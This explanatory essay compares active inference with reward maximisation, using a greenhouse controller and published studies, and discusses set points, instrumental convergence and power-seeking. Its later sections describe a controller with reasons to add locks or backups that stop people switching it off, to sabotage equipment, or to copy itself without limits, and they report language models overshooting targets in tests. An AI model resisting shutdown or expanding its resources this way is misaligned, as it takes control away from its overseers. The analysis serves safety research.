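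Sophisticated inference, the recursive scheme, avoids both problems because it plans a response to every state the agent might reach. In the large-β limit it is the same as backward induction, and Da Costa and colleagues prove that it is Bellman optimal for any finite number of steps. They add that the published version of sophisticated inference does not usually perform exact inference in POMDPs, so the reward it collects there depends on how good its approximations are.

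### Two reductions that hold for any β

The limit is unnecessary in a deterministic world. If the agent knows the state and every action has one known result, each action sequence leads to one trajectory. The prediction then has zero entropy, and G is the summed surprisal of that trajectory under C. Minimising G is therefore the same as maximising the sum of ln C, which is a return with ln C as the reward.

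Suppose the air is always warm when the heater is on and cool when it is off, and C is 70 per cent warm and 30 per cent cool. Ten warm steps have a G of 3.57 (10 × 0.357), while seven warm steps and three cool ones have a G of 6.11. A controller that minimises G therefore keeps the air warm all the time, and the 30 per cent preference for cool air has no effect on what it does.

The result depends on how the controller turns scores into actions. Da Costa and colleagues mention that an agent can draw its actions at random from the softmax probabilities instead of taking the most probable one. In this greenhouse, the softmax gives the heater a weight of exp(−0.357), which is 0.7, and no heater a weight of 0.3. A controller that draws at random therefore reproduces C exactly, while one that takes the most probable action ignores everything except C's peak, even though both use the same G. Reinforcement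 learning has a method similar to the random version, called maximum entropy reinforcement learning or control as inference. Da Costa and colleagues list it among the methods closest to active inference and say that, loosely, it minimises the risk part of G but not the ambiguity.

The other reduction allows chance, but needs full observation and the recursive scheme. The recursion can be written as

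G(a | s) = KL[ P(s′ | s, a) ‖ C(s′) ] + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest G available from s′)

This has the form of the Bellman equation, where the reward for each state and action is minus the KL divergence between the resulting distribution of next states and C. So for any β, a recursive active inference agent that observes its state also maximises reward.

Unusually, the reward depends on the machinery. If a heater turns cool air warm with probability 0.7, using it in cool air carries no penalty under a 70/30 C. If the heater is replaced with one that never fails, the same action carries a penalty of 0.357. The reward function has changed even though the grower's preferences are the same. Anyone writing this reward by hand would first need to know the transition probabilities, and would have to rewrite it after every repair.

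### Three controllers with the same C

Suppose the heater from the planning example now has a perfect thermometer. When on, it keeps warm air warm and warms cool air with probability 0.7. When off, warm air stays warm with probability 0.5 and cool air stays cool. The preferred distribution C is again 70 per cent warm and 30 per cent cool. Three controllers use C differently. The log-reward controller receives a reward of ln C at each step and maximises the total. The recursive controller minimises G using the recursion above. The share-matching controller aims for 70 per cent of steps to be warm in the long run.

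| Controller | In cool air | In warm air | Long-run share of warm steps | KL divergence of that share from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-reward | heater on | heater on | 100% | 0.357 |
| Recursive | heater on | heater off | 58% | 0.031 |
| Share-matching | heater on | heater off with probability 0.6 | 70% | 0 |

The log-reward controller receives a reward of −0.357 for a warm step and −1.204 for a cool one, so it never lets the air cool. The recursive controller compares each action's immediate result with C. In warm air, turning the heater off gives a 50 per cent chance of staying warm, a divergence of 0.087 from C. Leaving it on makes warm air certain, a divergence of 0.357, so the controller turns the heater off. A random mix of the two actions could give the 70 per cent chance of warm air that C specifies, but the recursion scores only individual actions.

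The recursive controller therefore seeks a preferred distribution only in a loose sense. It gets much closer to C than the log-reward controller does, but with a different heater it could end up further away. Only the share-matching controller has the long-run distribution as its objective.

### Why no fixed reward produces 70 per cent

The share-matching objective differs mathematically from a return. If the air is warm for a share d of the time, the average reward per step is d times the reward for warm air plus (1 − d) times the reward for cool air. This average is linear in d, so it is highest when the air is always warm or always cool, unless the two rewards are equal, in which case every share is equally good. No choice of the two rewards therefore makes 70 per cent better than every other share.

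The KL divergence from C is convex, so its graph is bowl-shaped and can have its lowest point in the middle. The divergence is 0.087 at a share of 50 per cent, zero at 70 per cent and 0.116 at 90 per cent.

Rewarding actions as well does not help, because in any MDP with a fixed reward of this kind, at least one optimal policy never randomises. In the greenhouse above, policies that depend only on the current temperature and never randomise can give 100 per cent, 58 per cent or zero, but not 70 per cent.

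*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that goals which are convex functions of occupancy cannot in general be expressed by a reward that stays fixed over time. It also shows that reinforcement learning can solve these problems if they are treated as a game in which one player sets the rewards and the other maximises them. For the KL divergence, the reward for a state is ln C minus the logarithm of the share of time the agent currently spends there. If the air has been warm 90 per cent of the time, warm air earns −0.25 and cool air earns 1.10, so the agent lets the air cool. At 50 per cent, warm air earns 0.34 and cool air −0.51. At 70 per cent, both earn zero. The paper's title is therefore right only if "reward" includes a reward that changes in response to what the agent does.

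Other reinforcement learning researchers were already using an objective of this kind. In *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) trained agents to make the distribution of states they visit match a target, which was usually uniform so that the agents would explore. Their method alternates between estimating how often the agent visits each state and rewarding it for going to states it visits less often than the target requires. The latest policy can overshoot, so they average over the policies from all rounds. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge this work when they contrast matching a distribution with maximising reward. Matching is not unique to active inference, and many active inference agents do not do it.

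Sometimes a reward cannot express a preference because of how the state is defined. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered tasks given as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. They found tasks of each type that no reward on the current state and action can capture.

The greenhouse grower wants the controller to open the vent exactly once a day, at dawn or at dusk, and doesn't mind which. Suppose the reward depends only on the time of day and on whether the vent opens. Then the returns for opening it at both times and at neither add up to the same total as the returns for dawn alone and dusk alone, because each pair contains the same four rewards. The two acceptable policies therefore cannot both have higher returns than the two unacceptable ones.

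Adding "already opened today" to the state solves this, because a reward for the grower's task is then easy to write. Da Costa and colleagues similarly turn rewards for transitions into rewards for states by defining a larger state that includes the previous state and action. Adding a running count of warm steps to the state would likewise let a fixed reward produce a share of seven in ten.

Even a reward with memory cannot express every preferred distribution. A grower might want the probabilities themselves to be 70/30 on a single night. That night will be either warm or cool, and a reward can only score what happened, not the probabilities behind it. The expected value of any reward, even one that depends on the whole history, is linear in the probabilities of the histories, so a 70/30 chance can never score higher than both a certainly warm night and a certainly cool one. The grower's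 preference therefore violates the independence axiom, one of the conditions that the reward hypothesis needs. A preferred distribution can express this goal, which no reward can. It is less clear that growers often have such goals. Someone who asks for 70 per cent warm nights probably wants seven warm nights out of ten, which a reward with memory can express.

### Rewards that depend on beliefs

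When the thermometer is noisy, the controller plans from its belief, which here is the probability that the air is warm. The recursion still works if it runs over beliefs instead of states, because the next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the new reading. The reward for each step is minus the one-step G.

In an ordinary POMDP, the reward for a belief is the average of the rewards for the states, weighted by their probabilities. If the controller thinks warm and cool equally likely, its expected reward must be halfway between the rewards it would expect if it were certain of warm air and if it were certain of cool air. A reward for being well informed breaks this rule. The negative entropy of the belief, for example, is zero when the controller is certain of either state and −0.693 when it thinks them equally likely, where the rule requires zero. No reward for temperatures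 alone has this effect. The information gain in G is also a reward of this kind, since it depends on how much the agent expects a reading to change its belief.

An agent with an ordinary reward will still give up some reward for information it can use. For example, it will consult a better thermometer at six o'clock if the reading could change what it does at ten past. On the last step before somebody switches the controller off, the reading has no value to this agent because it can't improve any later action. The active inference controller still gives that reading a better score. Sajid and colleagues explain the difference by saying that uncertainty is a property of the agent's belief, not of the hidden state.

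We can therefore call active inference reward maximisation if we allow rewards to depend on the agent's beliefs. The environment alone then no longer determines the reward. A grower who watched only the greenhouse could not work out the controller's reward, because it also depends on the controller's beliefs.

### The FrozenLake comparison

Sajid and colleagues compared the two frameworks on a modified version of FrozenLake, a small standard test for reinforcement learning. The agent starts in a corner of a three-by-three grid of ice and has up to 15 moves to reach a frisbee. One of two squares holds the frisbee and the other has a hole. Reaching either square ends the episode, and reaching the frisbee scores 100.

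They tested five agents. Two used Q-learning, a model-free method that learns a value for each action in each state. One took a random action 10 per cent of the time, and the other began by acting entirely at random and gradually stopped doing so. A Bayesian model-based agent learned probabilities for the effects of its moves and for the location of the reward. An active inference agent had preferences of +4 nats for the frisbee and −4 for the hole, and a "null" version of it had no preferences. Each agent went through 200 runs of 500 episodes. In one condition the frisbee stayed in place, and in the other it swapped places with the hole at episodes 21, 121, 141, 251 and 451.

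| Agent | Average score, fixed frisbee | Average score, moving frisbee |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random actions | 97.79 | 66.08 |
| Q-learning, decreasing randomness | 80.44 | 65.13 |
| Bayesian model-based | 99.76 | 64.39 |
| Active inference | 99.88 | 98.90 |
| Active inference, no preferences | 50.03 | 50.22 |

The active inference agent and the Bayesian agent performed almost equally well when the frisbee stayed in place. When the frisbee moved, the active inference agent led by more than 30 points. The active inference agent recovered from a swap within one episode, while the reinforcement learning agents took about 40 episodes to recover from the first swap.

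We can learn little about preferences and rewards from this lead. Sajid and colleagues had built the two possible layouts into the active inference agent's model, so after one fall into the hole it could infer that the layout had switched. The Bayesian agent had no such variable and had to unlearn hundreds of episodes of evidence. The researchers acknowledge that a reinforcement learning agent with explicit beliefs about the layout might do equally well.

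A smaller comparison in the same paper is more directly relevant to translating rewards into preferences. The researchers varied the rewards, converted each set into matching preferences, and ran 100 agents of each kind for 100 episodes with the frisbee kept in one place. When the frisbee was worth 100 and the hole −100, the Bayesian agent scored 99.77 in an average of 3.02 moves, and the active inference agent scored 99.52 in 3.03. When the hole carried a penalty and the frisbee was worth nothing, every kind of agent scored zero and used all 15 moves, because they had a reason to avoid the hole but none to go anywhere else. With no rewards or preferences at all, Q-learning still scored zero, but the Bayesian agent scored 39.94 and the active inference agent 44.00, because both kept wandering into the frisbee's square or the hole.

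Sajid and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian agent and the active inference agent are implicitly equivalent if one treats preferences as rewards. They also warn that FrozenLake is not representative, and that the two agents might behave differently in a maze with a noisy attraction and no reward. The warning is justified. If a neutral score counts as 0 nats, preferences of +4 and −4 give the frisbee a probability of about 0.98, which is close to the large-β case in which the theorems predict agreement. The task also ends as soon as the agent arrives, so the agent has no long-run share of time to match to its preferences. Testing matching against maximising would need a task like the 70/30 greenhouse.

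### Does one framework contain the other?

Da Costa and colleagues present expected utility as what remains of G when ambiguity and intrinsic value are removed. Sajid and colleagues similarly suggest that reinforcement learning can be seen as a limiting or special case of active inference. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, examines this claim from an economics perspective and finds that some of the arguments for it compare active inference with a weak version of the rival theory.

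One of these arguments uses a T-shaped maze. Either the left or right arm holds a reward, the other holds an equal punishment, and a cue at the bottom of the maze shows which arm has the reward. The agent has two moves and cannot leave an arm once it enters. Kuhn points out that a competent expected utility agent prefers to read the cue, because guessing is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1), or zero, while reading the cue and then collecting the reward is worth 1. Advocates of active inference had reported that an expected utility agent is indifferent to the cue and does badly.

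In another version of the maze, the agent can leave a wrong arm and correct its mistake. Over two steps, a right first guess then earns 2, a wrong one earns 0, and going to the cue first earns 1. Guessing and going to the cue first both average 1, so an agent that cares only about average reward is indifferent between them. Economists have long used curved utility functions to model people who dislike risk. If utility is the square root of total reward, guessing has an expected utility of about 0.71 and going to the cue first has a utility of 1, so the agent goes to the cue even though it places no separate value on information.

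Kuhn's reply works for this maze, but aversion to risk and interest in information are different motives. The risk-averse agent visits the cue because the visit narrows the spread of its rewards. It would have no reason to look at a cue that could not affect any reward, whereas an active inference agent would.

Kuhn also gives a case in which expected utility seems the more flexible theory. A paraglider can climb a 1-kilometre mountain with a 60 per cent chance of success or a 1.5-kilometre mountain with a 40 per cent chance, and failure on either means ending up in a chasm at height zero. Both plans have an expected height of 0.6 kilometres and the same entropy, so an active inference agent whose C comes from height is indifferent. A risk-averse utility maximiser chooses the lower mountain. The active inference agent will choose it too if a designer puts the curved utility into the formula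 for C instead of the raw height, so the example is less damaging than it looks. It does show that the designer still has to choose which quantity to translate into C.

Kuhn proposes that active inference resembles expected utility with a limit on deliberation. In information-theoretic bounded rationality, an agent starts with a default distribution over outcomes and maximises expected utility minus a penalty for moving away from that default, equal to 1/β times the KL divergence from it. Kuhn shows that in an MDP this leads to the same objective as active inference. The derivation assumes that the resulting preferred distribution does not depend on the action, although the default distribution it is built from normally does.

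In a POMDP, the bounded agent's objective is the free energy of the expected future, which Millidge and colleagues proposed in place of G and which has no ambiguity term. So the two theories agree when the agent can see its state, but differ on how it should treat a noisy sensor.

In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri accept that active inference combines perception, planning and learning under one kind of objective, but argue that goals do not emerge from minimising free energy alone. A designer has to specify the preferred distribution, C, and doing so "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". A C concentrated on one state resembles a sparse reward, given only at the goal, and a C spread over nearby states resembles a dense one. A series of intermediate preferences resembles reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards along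 the way. Larger active inference systems often include the environment's reward directly among the observations, with a preference for high values.

In *Distributional Active Inference*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) go further in the same direction. They rederive active inference from Bayesian and causal principles and find that the desired state distribution takes the place of the reward function. Apart from model learning, the objective for choosing actions is the logarithm of that distribution plus a bonus for varied actions, which they identify with maximum entropy reinforcement learning. They judge that active inference had so far brought no major gains to leading reinforcement learning methods and had mostly rediscovered known ways of rewarding exploration. Their own algorithm nevertheless combines active inference with a form of reinforcement learning that predicts the whole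 distribution of returns.

Sajid and colleagues would answer that the two differ in where the goal comes from. They define reinforcement learning as having the environment send a reward signal, while in active inference a reward is one more observation, which a particular agent may or may not prefer. They also argue that a scheme motivated only by reward has no purpose when there is no reward, whereas an active inference agent still has a reason to learn about its surroundings. Reinforcement learning researchers do add curiosity bonuses, but Sajid and colleagues regard these as tools for earning more reward later, not as part of the definition. This is a fair point about definitions, but a weaker one about working systems, which can include the bonus anyway. In their own experiment, the Bayesian reinforcement learning agent kept exploring without any reward.

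Studies of people do not settle the matter either. Da Costa and colleagues cite evidence that people explore and keep their options open even when they are told to maximise reward, but they note that exploring generally helps to earn more reward in the long run. A reward maximiser that plans for the long run would therefore also explore to some extent.

The designers' argument is the hardest for the grower to answer. With β = 1, a C of 70/30 corresponds to rewarding warm air 0.85 more than cool air, and the grower has to choose either the ratio or the reward difference. Specifying 70/30 gives the controller a different task only if it has been built to treat 70 per cent as a target share. The recursive scheme does this approximately, but a standard planner in a predictable greenhouse does not do it at all.

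## Does a preferred distribution give the agent a point at which to stop?

If a preferred distribution has a peak, heating the greenhouse past that peak makes things worse by the agent's own measure. This gives the agent a reason to stop raising the temperature, but it does not limit the effort the agent may put into keeping it at the peak.

### A target with a centre

Suppose the 22-degree controller's C is a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 22 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. If the controller predicts readings with the same spread around a temperature m, the KL divergence from C is (m − 22)² / 2. This is zero at 22 degrees, 4.5 nats at 25 and 32 nats at 30. Being too cold counts the same as being too warm, so the divergence at 19 degrees is also 4.5 nats. The warmth maximiser gets 22 points at 22 degrees, 25 at 25 and 30 at 30, and its score keeps rising with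 the temperature until the heater reaches its limit.

C specifies the spread of the readings as well as their centre. Suppose better insulation would halve the standard deviation to 0.5 degrees. The divergence would rise from zero to 0.318, so a controller that minimises it would not choose the insulation. A controller that maximises the average of ln C would choose it, because the average surprisal would fall by 0.375. In a fully predictable greenhouse, both controllers would aim for the peak of C.

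A reward of −(T − 22)² / 2, where T is the reading, would also make a reward maximiser aim for 22, so most of the benefit comes from the shape of the objective. The reward does need a peak. A reward of one point for any reading of at least 22 has an upper limit, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid 40 degrees. Active inference has a small advantage because probabilities must add up to one, so C cannot keep rising forever on an unlimited scale, although it can rise all the way to the top of a real thermometer's scale.

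Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, defends targets of this kind on biological grounds. Homeostasis is the way a living body keeps quantities such as temperature and water within a range, and too much of something the body needs harms the same need it was meant to serve. Pihlakas also makes a claim that is harder to defend, that bounded objectives lower the stakes and so weaken the incentive for extreme actions.

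### What a backup heater is worth

Suppose the heater has a 1 per cent chance of failing at each step, and a failure leaves the greenhouse at 10 degrees for that step. Under the normal C, the penalty for a reading of 10 is 72 nats above the minimum, so failures add an average of 0.72 nats per step. A backup heater that cuts the chance of failure to 0.01 per cent lowers this average to 0.0072. It therefore reduces the penalty by about 0.71 nats per step, or about 7,100 nats over 10,000 steps (69 days at one step every ten minutes). The controller would accept more than 1,500 readings of 25 degrees to get that backup.

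The same calculation applies to a spare power supply, a store of fuel, a lock on the control panel, or anything else that stops people from switching the controller off, if the greenhouse would cool to 10 degrees without it. None of these measures heats the air above 22 degrees. Although the objective has a minimum, the agent can still find ways to lower it by thousands of nats before reaching that minimum.

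These figures count only average surprisal. The full KL divergence also subtracts the entropy of the agent's predictions, which lowers the saving to about 0.66 nats a step. The divergence reaches zero only when failures are as rare as they are under C, which gives readings of 10 degrees or less a probability of about 2 in 10³³. The controller therefore has a point at which it would stop adding precautions, but no real greenhouse will reach it.

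A grower could move the stopping point by giving failures a realistic probability. Suppose C puts 99 per cent on a warm greenhouse and 1 per cent on a cold one. A heater that fails 1 per cent of the time then matches C exactly, and cutting failures to 0.01 per cent would raise the divergence by 0.0095 nats. The controller would therefore not add the backup heater, and would even have a slight reason to sabotage a heater that was too reliable. A planner that seeks only the most probable outcome under C would ignore the 1 per cent and add the backup anyway.

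The value of shutdown depends on how the model represents it. If C covers the air temperature and the controller adds up G to a fixed date, shutdown counts as a long run of cold steps. If the sum instead ends at shutdown because no more readings arrive, each further step can only add to G, since risk is never negative and, with a finite list of possible readings, neither is ambiguity. The plan with the lowest total is then the one that ends soonest, so the controller has a reason to switch itself off. A warmth maximiser whose points stop at shutdown has a reason to stay on. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the ranking of plans of equal length, but here it can determine whether the agent has a reason to continue.

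### Instrumental convergence

The backup calculation illustrates instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same intermediate goals. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that goal-seeking systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change, because each of these helps with nearly every goal. In the greenhouse, guarding its goals would mean protecting C from a grower who edits it.

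The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument and applied it to goals that an agent can finish. He imagined a machine whose task is to make a million paperclips. Once it has made them, it cannot be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it still has a use for another count, a better camera or a faster computer. The remaining doubt may be tiny, but if nothing else matters to the machine, it has reason to use any amount of resources to reduce it.

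Active inference gives the agent another reason to improve its instruments, because its score includes ambiguity. A thermometer that is wrong one time in ten adds 0.325 nats of ambiguity at every step. A perfect replacement would remove about 3,250 nats over 10,000 steps, even if the greenhouse were already at the right temperature.

Active inference can be read as a formalisation of instrumental convergence, but only for an agent that plans over a long future and has the means to enlarge its own powers. The framework does not fix how far ahead an agent should plan. The natural choice is the agent's whole life, which for a machine may have no set end, and G added up over an endless future usually has no finite value. The agent can still make progress by learning to plan further ahead and to carry out its plans more reliably, and these abilities help with almost any C. The reading does not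 apply to active inference in general, because the formula for G works just as well with a two-hour horizon and two actions.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced the informal argument with a counting argument. In their simplest example, the video game character Pac-Man can go left and die at once, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximiser stays alive under four of them, because two of the three outcomes require it to be alive. The argument doesn't require unbounded utilities.

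"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" proves that the same tendency appears under many other ways of choosing, including a softmax over utilities and deliberately picking the worst option. These ways of choosing share a property called retargetability. Roughly, whenever the agent's settings lead it to the smaller set of outcomes, rearranging those settings would lead it to the larger set instead. If the larger set contains several copies of the smaller one, most settings favour the larger set.

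One of their theorems covers every choice that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. A KL divergence is not an expected utility, so the theorem does not automatically cover active inference. But the counting argument still applies when the agent can see its state, because swapping two outcomes in both the prediction and C leaves the divergence unchanged. For example, C can assign the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to death, the cherry and the apple in six different orders. An agent that minimises the divergence stays alive in four of the six, as does the maximiser.

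The argument relies on counting possible goals, and growers do not pick their goals at random. It therefore gives more reason to be suspicious of agents with unknown or arbitrary goals than to predict what any one agent will do. Turner and Tadepalli also say that they do not yet see how to apply their main theorem to partially observable problems with infinitely many states.

An agent's abilities also limit what it will do. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game with few rewards, the learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of reward in their analysis can send it elsewhere. A household thermostat is harmless for a similar reason, since none of its actions can buy a generator. The greenhouse controller poses this risk only once somebody connects it to an ordering system.

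### Ways to limit effort

A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough, an idea Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s. Turner and Tadepalli model it as an agent that chooses at random among all options whose expected utility reaches a threshold. In the Pac-Man example with a threshold of 3, the outcomes worth 10 and 5 qualify. The satisficer survives if death is worth 0 and survives half the time otherwise. Averaged over the six orders, it survives two-thirds of the time, as often as the maximiser. Turner and Tadepalli prove a similar result for quantilisers, which choose at random from the top fraction of options.

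Suppose the greenhouse controller satisfices, accepting any plan that scores below 1 nat per step. Leaving the heater alone scores 0.72, so the controller no longer needs the backup. But plans that include a backup are acceptable too. If one acceptable plan leaves the equipment alone and nine add to it, a random choice adds equipment nine times out of ten. A rule that breaks ties in favour of the plan that changes least would prevent this, but the restraint would then come from that rule, and the threshold would only allow the controller to choose that plan.

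Another remedy is to penalise effort, which a designer can do within C by adding a preference about electricity. Suppose the controller also prefers daily consumption to be near 20 kilowatt-hours, with a standard deviation of 2, and currently uses exactly 20. Each backup cuts the remaining chance of failure by a factor of ten and uses 2 kilowatt-hours a day on standby. The total penalty is the sum of the penalties for temperature and electricity.

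| Backup added | Daily saving on temperature (nats) | Added daily penalty for electricity (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 93.3 | 0.5 |
| Second | 9.3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 0.9 | 2.5 |

The controller buys two backups and stops, because the savings shrink with each purchase while the penalty grows, and a third isn't worth buying. This is the most convincing version of the argument for preferred distributions, since the stopping point comes from several targets competing for the same resources. However, a reward maximiser with the same peaked penalties would also stop at two.

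The limit applies only to what the controller measures. Diesel generators do not appear on the electricity meter, so the controller could buy any number of them. It could also set up a second controller with no preference about electricity, which would pursue reliability without limit. This may take little more than copying the software and deleting one term. Supporters of set points (target values with a penalty on both sides) can reply that the original controller should count any harm the copy does to its other targets. That helps if the controller's model connects the copy's actions to those targets, which the designer has to ensure. Pihlakas plans to test this problem with an agent that can create two types of helper, well-behaved ones and runaway optimisers, and has to learn to create only the first type.

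Finite horizons limit effort by reducing the benefit that the agent foresees. A controller that looks two hours ahead values the backup heater at 8.6 nats, and one with a discount factor of 0.9 values it at about 7.1. If installation carries a penalty of 20 nats, neither will install the heater, even though it would make up for that penalty in under five hours. A short horizon therefore also rules out sensible maintenance. And a controller that plans afresh every ten minutes always has another two hours ahead of it, so its horizon limits how much it will invest at one time but doesn't give it a point at which to stop. For that, the task itself needs an end, such as the day of the harvest.

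Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have developed aspiration-based agents, which keep the expected value of some quantity within a range set by the designer instead of making it as high as possible. Suppose the grower asks for an expected temperature between 21 and 23 degrees. With a 1 per cent chance of failure, the expected temperature is 21.88 degrees. With the backup, it is 21.9988 degrees. Both are within the range, so the agent has no reason to prefer the backup and can choose between the plans by other criteria, such as how little each one changes.

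The agent still has a reason to prevent failures that would take the expected temperature out of the range. If people switched the heater off 20 per cent of the time, the expected temperature would be 19.6, and the agent would have to act. But it could stop once the chance of a cold greenhouse fell to one in twelve, whereas the controller with the normal C would keep reducing that chance. A greenhouse that is at 10 degrees half the time and 34 the other half also averages 22, so an aspiration for the expected temperature alone doesn't limit variation. Heitzig and his colleagues allow aspirations for several quantities at once, and a grower could use this to limit the variation too.

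A designer can also limit what the agent is able to do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that this is necessary for any agent that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes. Two assumptions in their model should favour bounded objectives. The true value of every outcome lies between −1 and 1, and the objective that the agent receives ranks some outcome highest, so the agent cannot keep finding better outcomes for ever. They still give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent produces a catastrophe, which they define as a result below a safety threshold. They set this threshold no higher than the best expected result of a policy chosen with no information about the world or the designer's wishes.

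One paper compares two humanoid robots. One runs on an untrained neural network, so it falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary objective. The untrained robot is useless but safe, and the danger comes entirely from competence. The paper assumes that the objective is wrong in some important respect, because human preferences are too complex to write down in full. Under the same conditions, it shows that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results.

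These theorems concern expected reward, so they apply to an active inference agent only when it acts like a reward maximiser. Many active inference agents do, including any that takes the action with the lowest G in a predictable world. For those agents, having 22 degrees as the best outcome provides no safety if C leaves out something people care about.

### When approaching the set point is the reward

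Reinforcement learning also has a version of the set point. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed in 2014, the agent has internal quantities with set points, and its "drive" measures how far those quantities are from their set points. The reward for each step is the reduction in drive, so food gives positive reward when the agent is hungry and zero or negative reward when it is full.

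Suppose the greenhouse controller's drive is the squared distance from 22 degrees. Warming the air from 18 to 20 degrees reduces the drive from 16 to 4 and earns 12 points. The next two degrees earn 4 points, and going on to 24 loses 4. A controller that lets the air cool from 22 to 20 and then warms it again loses 4 points and gets them back. With a discount factor of 0.9, it loses 0.4 points overall. The controller therefore no longer gains by letting in the frost to earn points for heating.

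Discounting is essential to the scheme. Without it, the rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, whatever happens in between. The controller could let the seedlings freeze at midnight and lose nothing, provided it had the greenhouse back at 22 degrees by the last step. With a discount factor γ below 1 and no end to the task, the return becomes

return = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γ D₂ + γ² D₃ + …)

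where D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at later steps. Maximising the return is then the same as keeping the discounted sum of future drives as small as possible. Keramati and Gutkin proved this equivalence, which makes their theory a bridge between reward and stability. It also brings back the backup problem, because an agent that minimises future drive has a reason to invest against every future failure.

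In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), an agent's energy has a set point of zero and falls by 0.003 at each step, while a meal adds 0.1. The agent's drive is the square of its energy. It can carry food to a partner who cannot reach it. The episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1, so overeating can end it as well as starvation. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), an agent whose energy drops below −0.7 can no longer move, and its partner has to feed it. Accidents also disable agents in the same way, with probability 0.0005 per step. The researchers set the safe range, and the agents have only a few simple actions, so the experiments do not test whether a capable agent would go to extremes to protect its energy supply.

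Having several set points can keep an agent from spending too long on any one of them. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), the agent moves over a landscape with several resources, each of which raises one internal quantity. If the agent stays where one resource is plentiful, the quantity that resource raises approaches its set point while the others run down, so the agent has to move on. Similarly, the greenhouse controller has to stop buying backups when its electricity use gets too high.

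### Do agents keep to a set point in tests?

An agent can receive an objective that peaks at a set point and still fail to follow it. Pihlakas built small grid worlds to test this, with a walled area of five by five squares. In one task, more food is always better. In another, the agent loses points for having too little or too much food inside it. A further task adds drink, with its own set point.

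The tests covered three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, each with three neural network designs. Each ran for 100 trials, and each trial had about a million training steps followed by 100 test episodes of 400 steps. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, had a single trial per task, with one practice episode and one test episode. A random agent and a set of handwritten rules gave approximate lower and upper bounds. The table shows average scores when the layout changed between episodes, with ranges for the algorithms tested on three networks.

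| Agent | Food, more is better | Food with a set point | Food and drink, each with a set point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| DQN | 19.86 to 19.88 | −91.56 to −90.68 | −184.37 to −182.10 |
| PPO | 4.47 to 9.46 | −92.35 to −92.28 | −184.61 to −184.48 |
| A2C | 0.50 to 0.62 | −92.33 to −92.29 | −184.56 to −184.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |
| Handwritten rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |

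DQN and GPT-4o-mini did as well as the handwritten rules when more food was better. With a set point, every learning agent did about as badly as the random one, although the handwritten rules show that the task has a simple solution. When the layout stayed the same, the best DQN improved to −72.91, still far below 8.20.

The totals don't establish that the agents maximised food and ignored the set point, because an agent can get a similar score by overeating or by starving. DQN and GPT-4o-mini collected plenty of food in the first task and A2C collected almost none, yet all three scored nearly the same on the second. The results do show that a reward that peaked at the set point was not enough for these algorithms to learn to stay there.

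In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the map and gave language models a simpler task. At each step the model reads the current level of some quantity and the rewards for its last action, and replies with the amount to add. The target level was 100. The level also drifts at random, by between −5 and +3 in the version with one quantity. The model earns one point per unit it adds and loses ten points per unit of distance from the target whenever the level is more than 10 away. It receives the full history of its actions and their results. Claude 3.5 Haiku, from Anthropic, and GPT-4o mini each ran ten trials of 100 steps on each task.

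Both models mostly kept a single quantity near its target and waited when it was too high. But when they had to control two quantities, each with its own target, both models drove one of them far beyond its target in some trials. Because the two quantities were independent, the models could have controlled both by applying the single-quantity strategy to each.

In one trial, GPT-4o mini controlled both quantities sensibly for the first few steps, then began adding too much to the second. By step 31 the second quantity was 309 above target. The model then added 20, 25, 30 and 35 on successive steps and kept increasing the amount with only brief interruptions. The second quantity finished 10,978 above its target of 100. At step 99 the model added 325 units, which earned 325 points for consumption, but the penalty for excess at that step was nearly 110,000. In another trial, GPT-4o mini behaved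 well for about 40 steps but finished with one quantity 227 above target.

In a related task with no set point, the agent could divide up to 10 units per step between two running totals, each with diminishing returns. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into the same total from step 11 to the end, finishing with totals of 1,076 and 154. By then, adding a unit to the smaller total would have earned about seven times as much as adding one to the larger. GPT-4o mini failed in much the same way in one trial, even though its instructions included a hint to balance the two.

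These models lost points by acting against their objective, whereas a planner that buys a thousand backups is following its objective. Pihlakas and Kuriakose hypothesise several causes, including that the models copy patterns from their own recent actions or fall back on a learned habit of maximising. A run of 20, 25, 30 and 35 fits the copying explanation well, because each number continues the pattern.

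The paper set out to catalogue the patterns and gives no overall failure rates, so it does not show how common runaway behaviour was. Both models are small and date from 2024, and far more capable ones have replaced them. Still, many of these failures appeared only after the models had behaved well for a while, so short tests would have missed them.

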